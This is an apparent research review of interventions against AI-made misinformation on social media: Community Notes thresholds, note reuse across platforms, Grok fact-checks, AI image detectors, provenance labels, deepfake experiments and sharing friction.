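This average is already adjusted for the raters' viewpoints and how generous they usually are. X requires a score of 0.40 for a note to qualify. A note with an average of 0.6 scores 0.32 after 10 ratings and qualifies after 18, while a note with an average of 0.5 needs 36. Requiring more ratings keeps X from displaying a note just because a few early raters liked it, but it also holds back good notes on posts that few contributors see.

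Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that met every requirement except the minimum score. A third of them had a high enough average but too few ratings. Waiting often doesn't help, because 44% of those notes that were at least 180 days old had received no further ratings from established contributors after their first day.

Laprevotte proposes comparing each new note with notes that X has already displayed. The rule uses four measures for each of the two political sides: the strength of the raters' support, the strength of their opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with extreme views. A new note qualifies if its evidence is at least as good on all eight measures as the evidence behind five displayed notes.

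Suppose five displayed notes each had six supporters on the left, five on the right and two opponents on each side. If we ignore the weights and the raters with extreme views, a new note with seven supporters on the left, six on the right and one opponent on each side would qualify, provided that it would still qualify if one more rater strongly opposed it and that raters had not rejected any note with evidence at least as good.

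Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 in the order they arrived. The rule selected 75.4% of the notes that X had displayed and another 35,945 that X had not. If X used the rule alongside its current algorithm, it would display 39% more notes.

The new rule helped less with speed. Notes that both methods selected appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier under it. The average gain was 9.3 hours because the rule greatly shortened some very long waits, but most reposting is over after waits that long. The larger benefit would come from adding notes to posts that now receive none.

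The extra notes were slightly worse than X's usual ones. X sometimes asks contributors to rate randomly chosen notes, which avoids the bias of people picking posts they care about. These raters found 85.8% of the extra notes helpful, compared with 90.8% of all the notes X displayed. About a third of the extra notes that the rule admitted before X finalized their status would have failed the rule once more ratings came in.

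The rule would also change how easily people can manipulate the system. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's algorithm. But five accounts working together could push through 17.7% of the notes they promoted, up from 4.0%. A replay can't show how raters would respond to a note already on display.

Nor would the rule do much for a fake that divides the parties, since it still requires support from both sides.

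### Reusing notes on other platforms

Raters would have less work if one approved note could serve many posts. Arora and colleagues, who counted the claims that recurred on Bluesky, also built a system that automatically matches posts there with notes from X. It first discards posts whose wording or meaning is far from that of any existing note. It then picks the three closest notes for each remaining post and uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether any of them applies.

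The system found 70.1% of the Bluesky posts known to match a note. In a separate sample of 186 matches it proposed, 72.6% were correct, and the rest would have put notes under posts they did not fit. Screening a million posts would cost about $151.

Some errors arose because the model used the note to fill in information missing from the post. One post mentioned an unnamed man who was sorry only because he had been caught. The model matched it to a note about a particular celebrity's apology, although nothing in the post identified the man. Errors like this could spread false accusations, which notes are meant to prevent.

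Reusing notes could still shorten the wait a little for Bluesky posts that appeared before the note was ready. Of these posts, 64% could have received the note sooner after posting than the original post on X did, with a median gain of about an hour and a half.

Arora and colleagues left out 398 notes on pictures and video, nearly half of the 864 English-language notes that remained after earlier filtering.

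### Asking Grok

Users who don't want to wait for a note can tag Grok in a reply to ask about a post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025. About 18% were requests to verify something. The typical verification request came 6.0 hours after the post, and Grok's median response time across all requests was under three minutes.

Among posts that eventually got a displayed note, the first note appeared a median of 21 hours after posting, about 15 hours later than the typical verification request. These figures cover different groups of posts, because most posts that users asked about never got a note. But on 86% of the posts that did, somebody had asked Grok something before the note appeared.

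Six hours is still late for a post that gets half its reposts in the first five hours. Grok can answer almost at once, but users tend to ask only after a post has reached them and raised doubts. Few other people see the replies, which had a median of 44 views. A chatbot can therefore inform the person who asked without doing much to slow the post's spread.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) uses newer data, from January and February 2026. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts in the main sample had a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. This gap is shorter than in 2025, but the researchers measured it differently, so notes may not have become faster.

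They also found that people doubt true posts about as often as false ones. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Perplexity, another AI system, reached the same verdict on most of a sample of these posts. X does not display Community Notes that confirm a post is accurate, although contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study. A chatbot may therefore be able to confirm that a recording is genuine when people wrongly dismiss it as AI-made, which Community Notes cannot do.

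It is less clear how far users should trust Grok's answers. Wack and Warren cite a study of 188 posts in which an earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Agreement that low makes it hard to tell who was right. In Wack and Warren's own data, only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

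### Recognising AI-made images

In Wack and Warren's sample, only about 5% of the questions Grok answered were about whether an image or video was real. To answer such questions, a chatbot often has to judge the picture itself. Chrysidis and colleagues tested how well AI can do this on 10,866 AI-made images that had circulated on X between 2023 and 2025, and the same number of real photographs with misleading captions. They compared three specialised detectors with three vision-language models, which can describe and discuss pictures.

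| System | Type | AI-made images identified | Real images wrongly called AI-made | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | Detector | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE | Detector | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| BFree | Detector | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Vision-language model | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Vision-language model | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Vision-language model | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

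Half the images were AI-made, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Real feeds contain a smaller share of AI-made images, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are AI-made. GPT-5-mini, the model with the fewest false alarms, would correctly flag 55 of them but also flag about 135 of the 900 real ones, so about seven in ten of its flags would be wrong.

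All six systems identified a smaller share of newer AI-made images than of older ones. RINE identified 75% of those from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, when its overall accuracy was 54%. Gemma 3 fell from 82% to 62%, and Grok 4.1 Fast from 61% to 46%. False alarms stayed about the same, so the additional errors were mostly missed fakes.

The test probably understates what a good checker could do. Chrysidis and colleagues gave the vision-language models only the image, without the post or a web search, and newer models may do better. The researchers relied partly on Gemma 3 to label the images, so some labels may be wrong and the test may have favoured Gemma 3. The test covered no video or sound, so it can't show how well these systems would handle a cloned voice like the one in the Pikesville recording.

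Combining detectors with vision-language models might help. All three detectors missed a clean-looking fake of the pope with a rainbow flag, which the vision-language models caught, perhaps because the scene was implausible. The detectors caught another fake that the vision-language models missed because its scene looked ordinary.

AI writers seem to have the same difficulty with fakes. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer's notes earned clearly better ratings than human notes on subjects such as health, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. They suggest giving the AI writer reverse image search and software that reads Google's SynthID watermark.

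Contributors already use chatbot answers as evidence. Chrysidis and colleagues found that about one in ten notes on AI-made images named a particular AI system, most often Grok, and that notes often linked to Grok's replies. If Grok mistakes a fake image for a real one, or a real one for a fake, a contributor can repeat the mistake in a note, and raters who also rely on Grok may not catch it.

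## Whether people act differently when told that media is AI-made

People believe a misleading picture a little less when a label tells them that AI made it, but in the largest experiments they were about as willing to share it as they were without the label. Labels that call a post false or misleading have a larger effect, but someone has to check the post first. Platforms also leave many AI-made posts unlabelled. Even when viewers know that a clip is fake, some still think worse of the person it shows.

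### How a label gets onto a post

Unlike a fact-check or a note, a provenance label could appear as soon as a video is posted. The software that makes the video can record in the file that AI made it, and the platform can read this record during the upload. In the formula *r*(1 − *S*), *S* would then be zero, so the label could affect all of the sharing instead of only the last quarter.

Platforms have four ways of learning that AI made a file. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, counted nine platforms that rely on metadata or watermarks.

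- Signed metadata. In 2021 six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing Content Credentials, a standard that a coalition called C2PA now oversees. A generator that follows it attaches a record of what made the file and signs the record cryptographically. Software can then detect changes to the record, but the signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting it.
- Watermarks. A generator can add a visible logo or, as Google's SynthID does, a pattern that only software can find.
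- Detection software. Pinterest and YouTube also look for signs of AI in the media itself, although such software makes many mistakes. YouTube lets creators remove a label that its own detector added, but not one based on a more reliable signal.
- Self-declaration. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram require uploaders to disclose realistic AI-made media, though Instagram's rule leaves out still images. X offers a label but does not oblige anyone to use it.

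The record can disappear at every stage between the generator and the feed:

1. Creation. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that the developers' version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials.
2. Saving. Sora's download button kept the credentials, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them.
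3. Upload. Generators and platforms use different formats. The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the press, explained the mismatch in IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. In March 2026 Instagram seemed to read the IPTC's own metadata but not Content Credentials, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret the version of Content Credentials that Google used.
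4. Publication. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, downloaded their own test posts from four platforms and found that most of the original signals had gone. The signals that survived were those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can read.
5. Display. Users could see 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's without opening the post's description. On TikTok, Stanusch and colleagues found that creators' own disclosures were often buried in long lists of hashtags.

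A labelled clip that someone saves and posts elsewhere may therefore carry no record of its origin. A disclosure in words can also be lost. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) describes a recording from Sudan's civil war in which a paramilitary leader seemed to plot with civilian politicians. Members of the public had made it with AI, and people knew this when it first circulated. Others later shared it as authentic, and national television broadcast it.

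### How often platforms label AI-made posts

Journalists and researchers have tested the system by uploading media they made with AI. The Washington Post posted one Sora video on eight platforms. In October 2025, the news site Indicator reported that it had posted 516 images and videos. It repeated the test five months later in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten generators.

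| Test | Uploads | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about half on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 15 of 105 images on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, making 59 posts on 4 platforms | 36 (61%) |

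The results have improved, most of all on Instagram, which labelled 14 of the 17 files in the latest test. But whether a file is labelled still depends on the combination of generator and platform. Instagram and X labelled both files made with OpenAI's tools, while TikTok labelled neither and YouTube did not label the one it received.

These tests probably overstate how well the system handles deception, because the testers uploaded their files without trying to hide anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 real posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. Among the 400 found by searching for subjects such as war, floods and Trump, they identified 43 deepfakes, defined broadly as realistic synthetic media that a viewer could take for real. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform label, and with so few posts, the true share could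 be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Platforms labelled deepfakes more often when the researchers had found them by searching for words such as "madewithai", which suggest that the creators were not hiding much.

Unlabelled deepfakes can have large audiences. The deepfakes in the sample, labelled or not, had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs that it was, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

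Governments have begun to require labels. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generators to put machine-readable marks in their output, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them visibly. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. People who post in a purely personal capacity are exempt, and they may account for much of this material. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels as one way for large platforms to reduce systemic risks, but does not strictly require them. In 2025, China's internet regulator issued measures that legally require AI-generated and synthetic content to be marked. By March 2026, India had either approved labelling rules or was about to bring them into force, according to Indicator.

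### Labels about origin and labels about harm

A process label describes how someone made a piece of media, for example "made with AI". A harm label warns that it could mislead people. Media can fit one label but not the other, such as an AI-made cartoon that deceives nobody or a real photograph with a false caption.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already judged misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

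The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that AI had made the image and that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Half the people who see no label believe the claim more strongly than that group's median. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 would leave 44% of people above that point, and a drop of 0.34 would leave 37%.

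The process label had almost no effect on sharing. It lowered willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment (95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.08) and by 0.07 in the second (−0.18 to 0.04). In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced willingness to share. People therefore seem somewhat more doubtful of a post when told it is AI-made, but not much less willing to share it. The outrage view would predict this, although people may also share a picture because it is funny or strange.

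*It Works When It Works* reports two more experiments, which tested labels on political images. The labels convinced people that humans had played a smaller part in making the images, whether or not this was true, but did not change how truthful people thought the images were or how willing they were to engage with them.

Process labels have a stronger effect on written news. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with 4,976 American and British participants in which the label lowered headlines' perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share them. This happened whether the headlines were true or false and whether people or AI wrote them, so the label did not help readers tell true from false. Readers seem to have assumed that AI had produced the whole story without human help. A label on a picture may not suggest this,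 since a person may still have written the caption.

An AI label can make a message seem less accurate without making it less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of British adults. An AI label on a text about a policy lowered the text's perceived accuracy and people's interest in the policy, but not their support for it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026).

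These experiments may not predict behaviour on a real platform. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person a single post, and some still missed the label at first. More people would miss it in a crowded feed. The public also knew less about generative AI in 2023 than it does now. Evidence from actual feeds is scarce, though Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies indicating that posts with AI labels could draw less engagement, which could give creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

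The best field evidence for harm labels, which warn that a post may be misleading, comes from Community Notes. These notes roughly halve later reposts but take hours to appear. Process labels only identify how media was made, so platforms can add them immediately without judging whether a post is true. But because the labels don't address whether the post is true, they give people little reason not to share it.

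Labels have even less effect because platforms apply them to only some AI-made fakes. If platforms label a fraction *c* of these fakes, the labels prevent *c* × *r* × (1 − *S*) of all sharing of them. With *c* at 33% and labels present from the start, a label that halved sharing would prevent about 16% of it, and one that reduced sharing by 5% would prevent less than 2%. Nobody has measured *r* for process labels on enraging fakes, but the results for images suggest that it is closer to 5% than to 50%.

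### Viewers who know that a clip is fake

Supporters of the information view assume that people will disregard a fabrication once they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with videos of invented people. In two of their three experiments, a local official seemed to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". After watching, participants judged whether the person was guilty and whether the video was fake, and explained their answers.

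In the first two experiments, a control group watched a version of the video in which slot machine noise covered the confession. The table shows how many people in each group thought the person was guilty because of what the video showed.

| | Confession covered by noise | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Warned viewers who accepted that it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 people) | 12.0% | Not tested | 53.3% | 53.8% |
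| Experiment 2 (275 people) | 10.4% | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| Experiment 3 (223 people) | Not tested | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

The figure of 44.7% also includes people who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

In the second experiment, the specific warning removed a little over 60% of the video's influence. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), the average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 in the control group. But about half of those who said the video was fake still relied on it to find the person guilty.

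The fictional setting may explain part of this, since the researchers invented both Carter and the video that participants used to judge him. People watching a crime film can think a character is guilty while knowing the film is fiction, and some participants may have reasoned the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. The groups were also small. Only 34 people in the second experiment saw the deepfake with a specific warning.

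A larger study found the same pattern. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 British participants a written account of a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Some first read that the video was a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false", which combines a process label with a harm label. The warning lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed clearly higher than among people who had read only the written account. Here the control group had the same background information as everyone else, although the case was still fictional.

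Deepfakes can also damage politicians' reputations when viewers doubt the videos are real. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. Participants found both videos much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of the politicians still fell, most of all among the politicians' own supporters.

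Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video, which made them believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. This is a bigger problem for the information view than the results with fictional characters, because participants already had opinions about Pelosi and Buma and could compare the clips with what they knew. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, so a fake is likely to affect voters more if they see it the evening before an election than a month before. The clips also had small visual glitches and used voice actors, so the results may not hold for current fakes.

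Simpler methods can mislead people about as well as AI. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The original was an interview about Christian values. The miscaptioned version kept the video but added a caption saying only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome. The "cheapfake", a fake made with simple editing, had the same caption and added von der Leyen's real words from other interviews. In the deepfake, a voice imitator spoke the false message and an app matched her lip movements to it. Participants rated the post and von der Leyen on scales from 1 to 7.

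| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Miscaptioned | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | about 2.7 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper prints 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but its comparisons with the other three versions all imply 2.73.)

Participants found the deepfake the least credible of the four versions, yet both it and the cheapfake left them with a stronger false belief about von der Leyen than the authentic video did. Only the deepfake significantly lowered ratings of her integrity compared with the authentic video, but the three manipulated versions did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that AI adds much harm beyond that of simple editing. Nobody told participants that the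 post was fake, so the experiment shows that people can pick up a false belief from a video they doubt, but it didn't test whether they keep that belief after a correction.

None of these studies measured whether warned viewers would share the clip, but they suggest why a label might not stop them. Someone who still thinks the accused is guilty may see nothing wrong with spreading the accusation.

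### What labels do to unlabelled and true posts

When platforms label some fakes, people may conclude that posts without labels are real. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which labels lowered belief in false claims illustrated with AI-made images, as intended. But participants also became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images, and more receptive to false claims illustrated with images made by people. This last effect would make miscaptioned photographs, which AI labels don't cover, more convincing.

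A reader who trusts unlabelled posts is making a mistake about the odds. In the sample of posts about risky subjects, 43 of 400 were deepfakes. If we remove the 14 that carried labels, 29 of the remaining 386 are still deepfakes. The absence of a label lowers the chance that a post is a deepfake only from about 11% to 7.5%. (This ignores labels on harmless AI-made posts.)

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns that labels can also reduce belief in true information, because people treat a picture's origin as evidence about the claim beside it. For example, a charity that illustrates an accurate appeal with an AI-made drawing may lose readers' trust. The Debrief reports an experiment on science posts in which an AI label lowered trust in correct information and made misinformation more credible. That contradicts the studies in which labels reduced belief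 in false claims, and may be specific to science, where some readers might think of a machine as more objective. Rijsbosch and colleagues' review of the research, which includes a 2023 study of provenance displays by Feng and colleagues, also lists lower belief in true claims and higher belief in unlabelled fakes among the possible drawbacks of labels.

For people who publish genuine footage, a false warning is more harmful than a missing one. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that a real video of the actor's confession was a deepfake. The share who thought Carter guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also lowered guilt ratings for the real video, although it did not make people more likely to call it fake. The researchers advise against general warnings because they seem to spread distrust without helping people identify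 fakes.

### Dismissing real footage as fake

Politicians can exploit this distrust by claiming that a genuine recording is AI-made. Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested whether this liar's dividend exists for video. In early 2024, 182 German-speaking participants each watched a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. They imagined seeing the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk, then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or said the video was a deepfake.

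Participants rated the two politicians' leadership ability higher after the false deepfake claim (4.39 and 4.07 out of 7) than after the apology (2.97 and 3.01). They were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video after the deepfake claim, but this belief explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Most of the rest may come from the apology itself, since a politician who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted it. The experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing, so it did not measure how much better a false denial works than silence, if at all.

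Earlier experiments by Schiff and colleagues, which Grohmann and colleagues summarise, did include such a group. When the evidence of a scandal was written, politicians who called it disinformation won more support than those who apologised or said nothing. When the evidence was a video, politicians who said that misinformation was everywhere won no more support than those who said nothing, though there were some signs that blaming opponents for the story helped. Half of those videos were already somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to deny. Grohmann and colleagues chose clips that few Germans would have seen, as would be true of a new, obscure recording that a politician had to explain away.

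The tactic failed in Sudan in July 2023, when the politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that a leaked recording of his conversation with two other men was AI-made. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement on X and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of it, while 1.9% accepted the claim. The most common argument was that AI could not have imitated the overlapping voices, local slang and background noise from a navigation device. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but would be much weaker now.

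Commenters were nearly as suspicious of a recording that was fake. In March 2024 a British-Israeli broadcaster shared an AI-made conversation in which Sudan's army chief seemed to plan attacks on civilians. Of 106 popular comments, 82.1% distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it. Few mentioned AI. More attacked the broadcaster's motives, and some accepted the recording as real but defended what the general seemed to say in it. Comments with many likes are a poor sample of public opinion, and Mohamed coded distrust of the story and distrust of the audio together. But in both cases people seem to have judged the recording largely by what they already thought of the person speaking or sharing it, and neither a label nor a denial is likely to change those opinions quickly.

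## What friction before sharing achieves

Twitter and TikTok reported that adding extra steps reduced sharing by about a fifth to a quarter. Reminders to think about accuracy made survey participants 10% less willing to share false headlines, and had a smaller effect in a trial on Facebook. Most friction doesn't require anyone to judge the post first, so it can apply from the first repost, long before a note appears. But the platform figures date from 2020 and 2021, and nobody seems to have tested friction on AI-made posts that provoke outrage.

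### Why small cuts can matter

A small cut in sharing can greatly shrink a cascade, because each prevented repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed from it. If each share of a clip causes 0.9 further shares on average, the expected cascade is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 posts. If friction makes everyone 10% less likely to share, that average falls to 0.81 and the expected cascade falls to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 posts, a 47% reduction.

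The gain is much smaller when most people repost directly from one large account. Suppose 1,000 followers repost a clip, and each of their reposts causes only 0.1 more on average. The clip gets about 1,111 reposts. With the same 10% cut, 900 followers repost it and each repost causes 0.09 more, for a total of about 989. That is an 11% reduction, only slightly more than the cut itself.

Real misinformation seems to fall between these cases. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) built a model from 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories in the 2020 American election. The model divides each burst of activity into five-minute steps, and the number of posts in each step depends on the story's visibility. Visibility rises with the follower counts of the people who have just posted and fades with time.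 To simulate a nudge, they reduced everyone's follower count by a fixed percentage. The table compares their results with the two examples above.

| Cut in individual sharing | Fall in total, long chains | Fall in total, one large account | Fall in total, simulated election stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 6% | 15% |
| 10% | 47% | 11% | 26% |
| 20% | 64% | 22% | 40% |
| 40% | 78% | 43% | 56% |

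The last column is close to what the simple formula gives if each share causes about 0.78 more shares. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues modelled all the posts about a story, including replies and new tweets, so the figure does not describe the reposts of a single clip. They also had no real intervention to compare with their predictions.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022, counting only how often ordinary users retweeted politicians and news outlets. It simulates an accuracy reminder that makes users 10% less likely to retweet untrustworthy sources. In the simulation, the average user made 0.3 fewer retweets a month, and the division of the audience into separate communities did not change. The model leaves out retweets between ordinary users, so a drop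 in one user's retweets could not reduce how often others retweeted.

Which example an enraging fake resembles depends on who posts it. Community Notes on X mainly shorten the chains of people reposting from one another, so many posts that receive notes have chains that friction could act on. A clip that a celebrity posts to loyal followers is closer to the second example.

### What Twitter tried in 2020

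According to The Publisher Newsletter's *Can Twitter shame users to share better?*, Twitter was testing a prompt in June 2020 that asked people retweeting an article they had not opened whether they would like to read it first. The prompt does little against a fabricated video that plays in the feed. By the November election, according to Input, Twitter was using it together with a second prompt, so the company's sharing figures for those weeks don't show the effect of each one separately.

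The second prompt changed the retweet button so that, from 20 October 2020, pressing it opened a box inviting users to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". They could still leave the box empty and retweet as before. Twitter reported in its *2020 election update* (2020) that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, and that the two together fell by 20%. These figures imply that quote tweets had made up only about 6% of sharing, so the additional quote tweets replaced few of the lost retweets.

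The company compared sharing before and after the change, but an election was also affecting what people shared at the time. It gave no separate figure for misleading posts, and inferred from the overall slowdown in sharing that they had slowed too.

Twitter restored the old retweet button on 16 December 2020, although its replacement had cut sharing by a fifth within two months. The company had hoped that the replacement would lead people to add thoughts of their own, but 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word. Social Media Today thought the real reason for the reversal was the drop in engagement.

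Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, measured the change independently using more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets, and confirmed that people shared significantly less news. Sharing fell more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones, so a prompt that treats every post alike can still affect one political side more than the other.

Twitter also warned users who tried to share tweets it had labelled as possibly misleading. The company attributed a 29% drop in quote tweets of labelled posts to the warning, according to MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020). This prompt was more like a fact-check than the other two, because Twitter first had to identify the misleading tweets.

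### TikTok's warning on unverified videos

TikTok introduced a similar warning for video in early 2021. When fact-checkers could not reach a conclusion about a video, TikTok put a banner on it, product manager Gina Hernandez explained in the company's announcement. Anyone who tried to share the video had to choose between "cancel" and "share anyway". Gizmodo reported that TikTok removed videos that fact-checkers had clearly debunked rather than labelling them.

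Irrational Labs, the behavioural consultancy that designed the prompt, reports in its summary *TikTok* that shares were 24% lower than in a control group. That is a better comparison than Twitter's before-and-after figures. But the consultancy was assessing its own design, and wrote that it was disclosing as much as it legally could.

The result matters here because it is the only platform figure for video. The banner also suits the early days of a case like the Pikesville recording, when checkers had suspicions but no proof. But it can appear only after a fact-checker has looked at the video. If half the sharing is over by then, a 24% cut in the rest prevents 12% of the total, not counting the further shares that the prevented ones would have led to.

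### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp once let users forward a message to as many as 256 people or groups at once, then reduced the limit to 20 and later to five. The company tested a limit in India before extending it worldwide in 2019, the radio station WCBE reported. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so it cannot inspect them for falsehoods, but it can count forwards.

De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, modelled the effect of forwarding limits using data from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They simulated a message spreading between groups that shared members. Each user who received it had a fixed chance of forwarding it, to no more groups than the limit allowed. A limit of five groups slowed the spread about tenfold compared with a limit of 256, and at most a hundredfold, but highly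 infectious messages still reached the whole network.

That last result follows partly from the model's assumptions. In the basic version people never lose interest, so a message that keeps moving eventually reaches everyone, and a limit can only delay it. De Freitas Melo and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which messages expire. A message that lasted 100 steps still reached more than half of the users. But in the real data, about 80% of the images that appeared in more than one group circulated for two days or less. Delaying such an image could keep many people from ever receiving it.

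Unlike a pop-up that lasts a few seconds, a delay also gives fact-checkers time to work. The researchers note that a platform could identify a spreading message after about 50 steps, when many people have seen it but not yet forwarded it, and block further forwarding. On an encrypted service, users would have to report the message first.

All these measures predate cheap AI video, and recent work has proposed field tests but not reported any. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The case against efficiency* that platforms sacrifice deliberation and trust for advertising revenue and engagement, and should consider slowing users down on purpose. Twitter's experiment ended after eight weeks, so it is unknown whether a 20% cut would last once people had learned to click through the extra step.

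### Pausing to explain and thinking about accuracy

Psychologists have tested whether people share more carefully if something makes them think first. In online experiments by Lisa Fazio in 2020, people were less willing to share false headlines if they first had to explain why each headline was accurate or not. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) summarises this work and cites other evidence that time pressure makes people worse at telling true headlines from false. Typing an explanation before every share would annoy most users, so researchers have looked for something less demanding.

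One candidate is the accuracy prompt. In the most common version, participants judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline before they see the others. The prompt doesn't tell them which of the later headlines are false. Its supporters think people mostly want to share accurate news but forget about accuracy while scrolling.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, pooled all 20 experiments their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to share false headlines averaged 0.34 without an accuracy prompt and 0.31 with one, a fall of about 10%. For true headlines it stayed at about 0.40. Discernment, the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines, rose by 72%, but only from about 0.05 to about 0.09.

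Pennycook and Rand included their unpublished experiments, which avoided the bias that arises when researchers publish only successes, but they did not include experiments from other laboratories. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated one of the group's studies on COVID-19 headlines and found no effect among 701 people. After they recruited another 882, a small improvement in discernment became statistically significant. Together, the results suggest that the effect is real but easy to miss in a study of a few hundred people.

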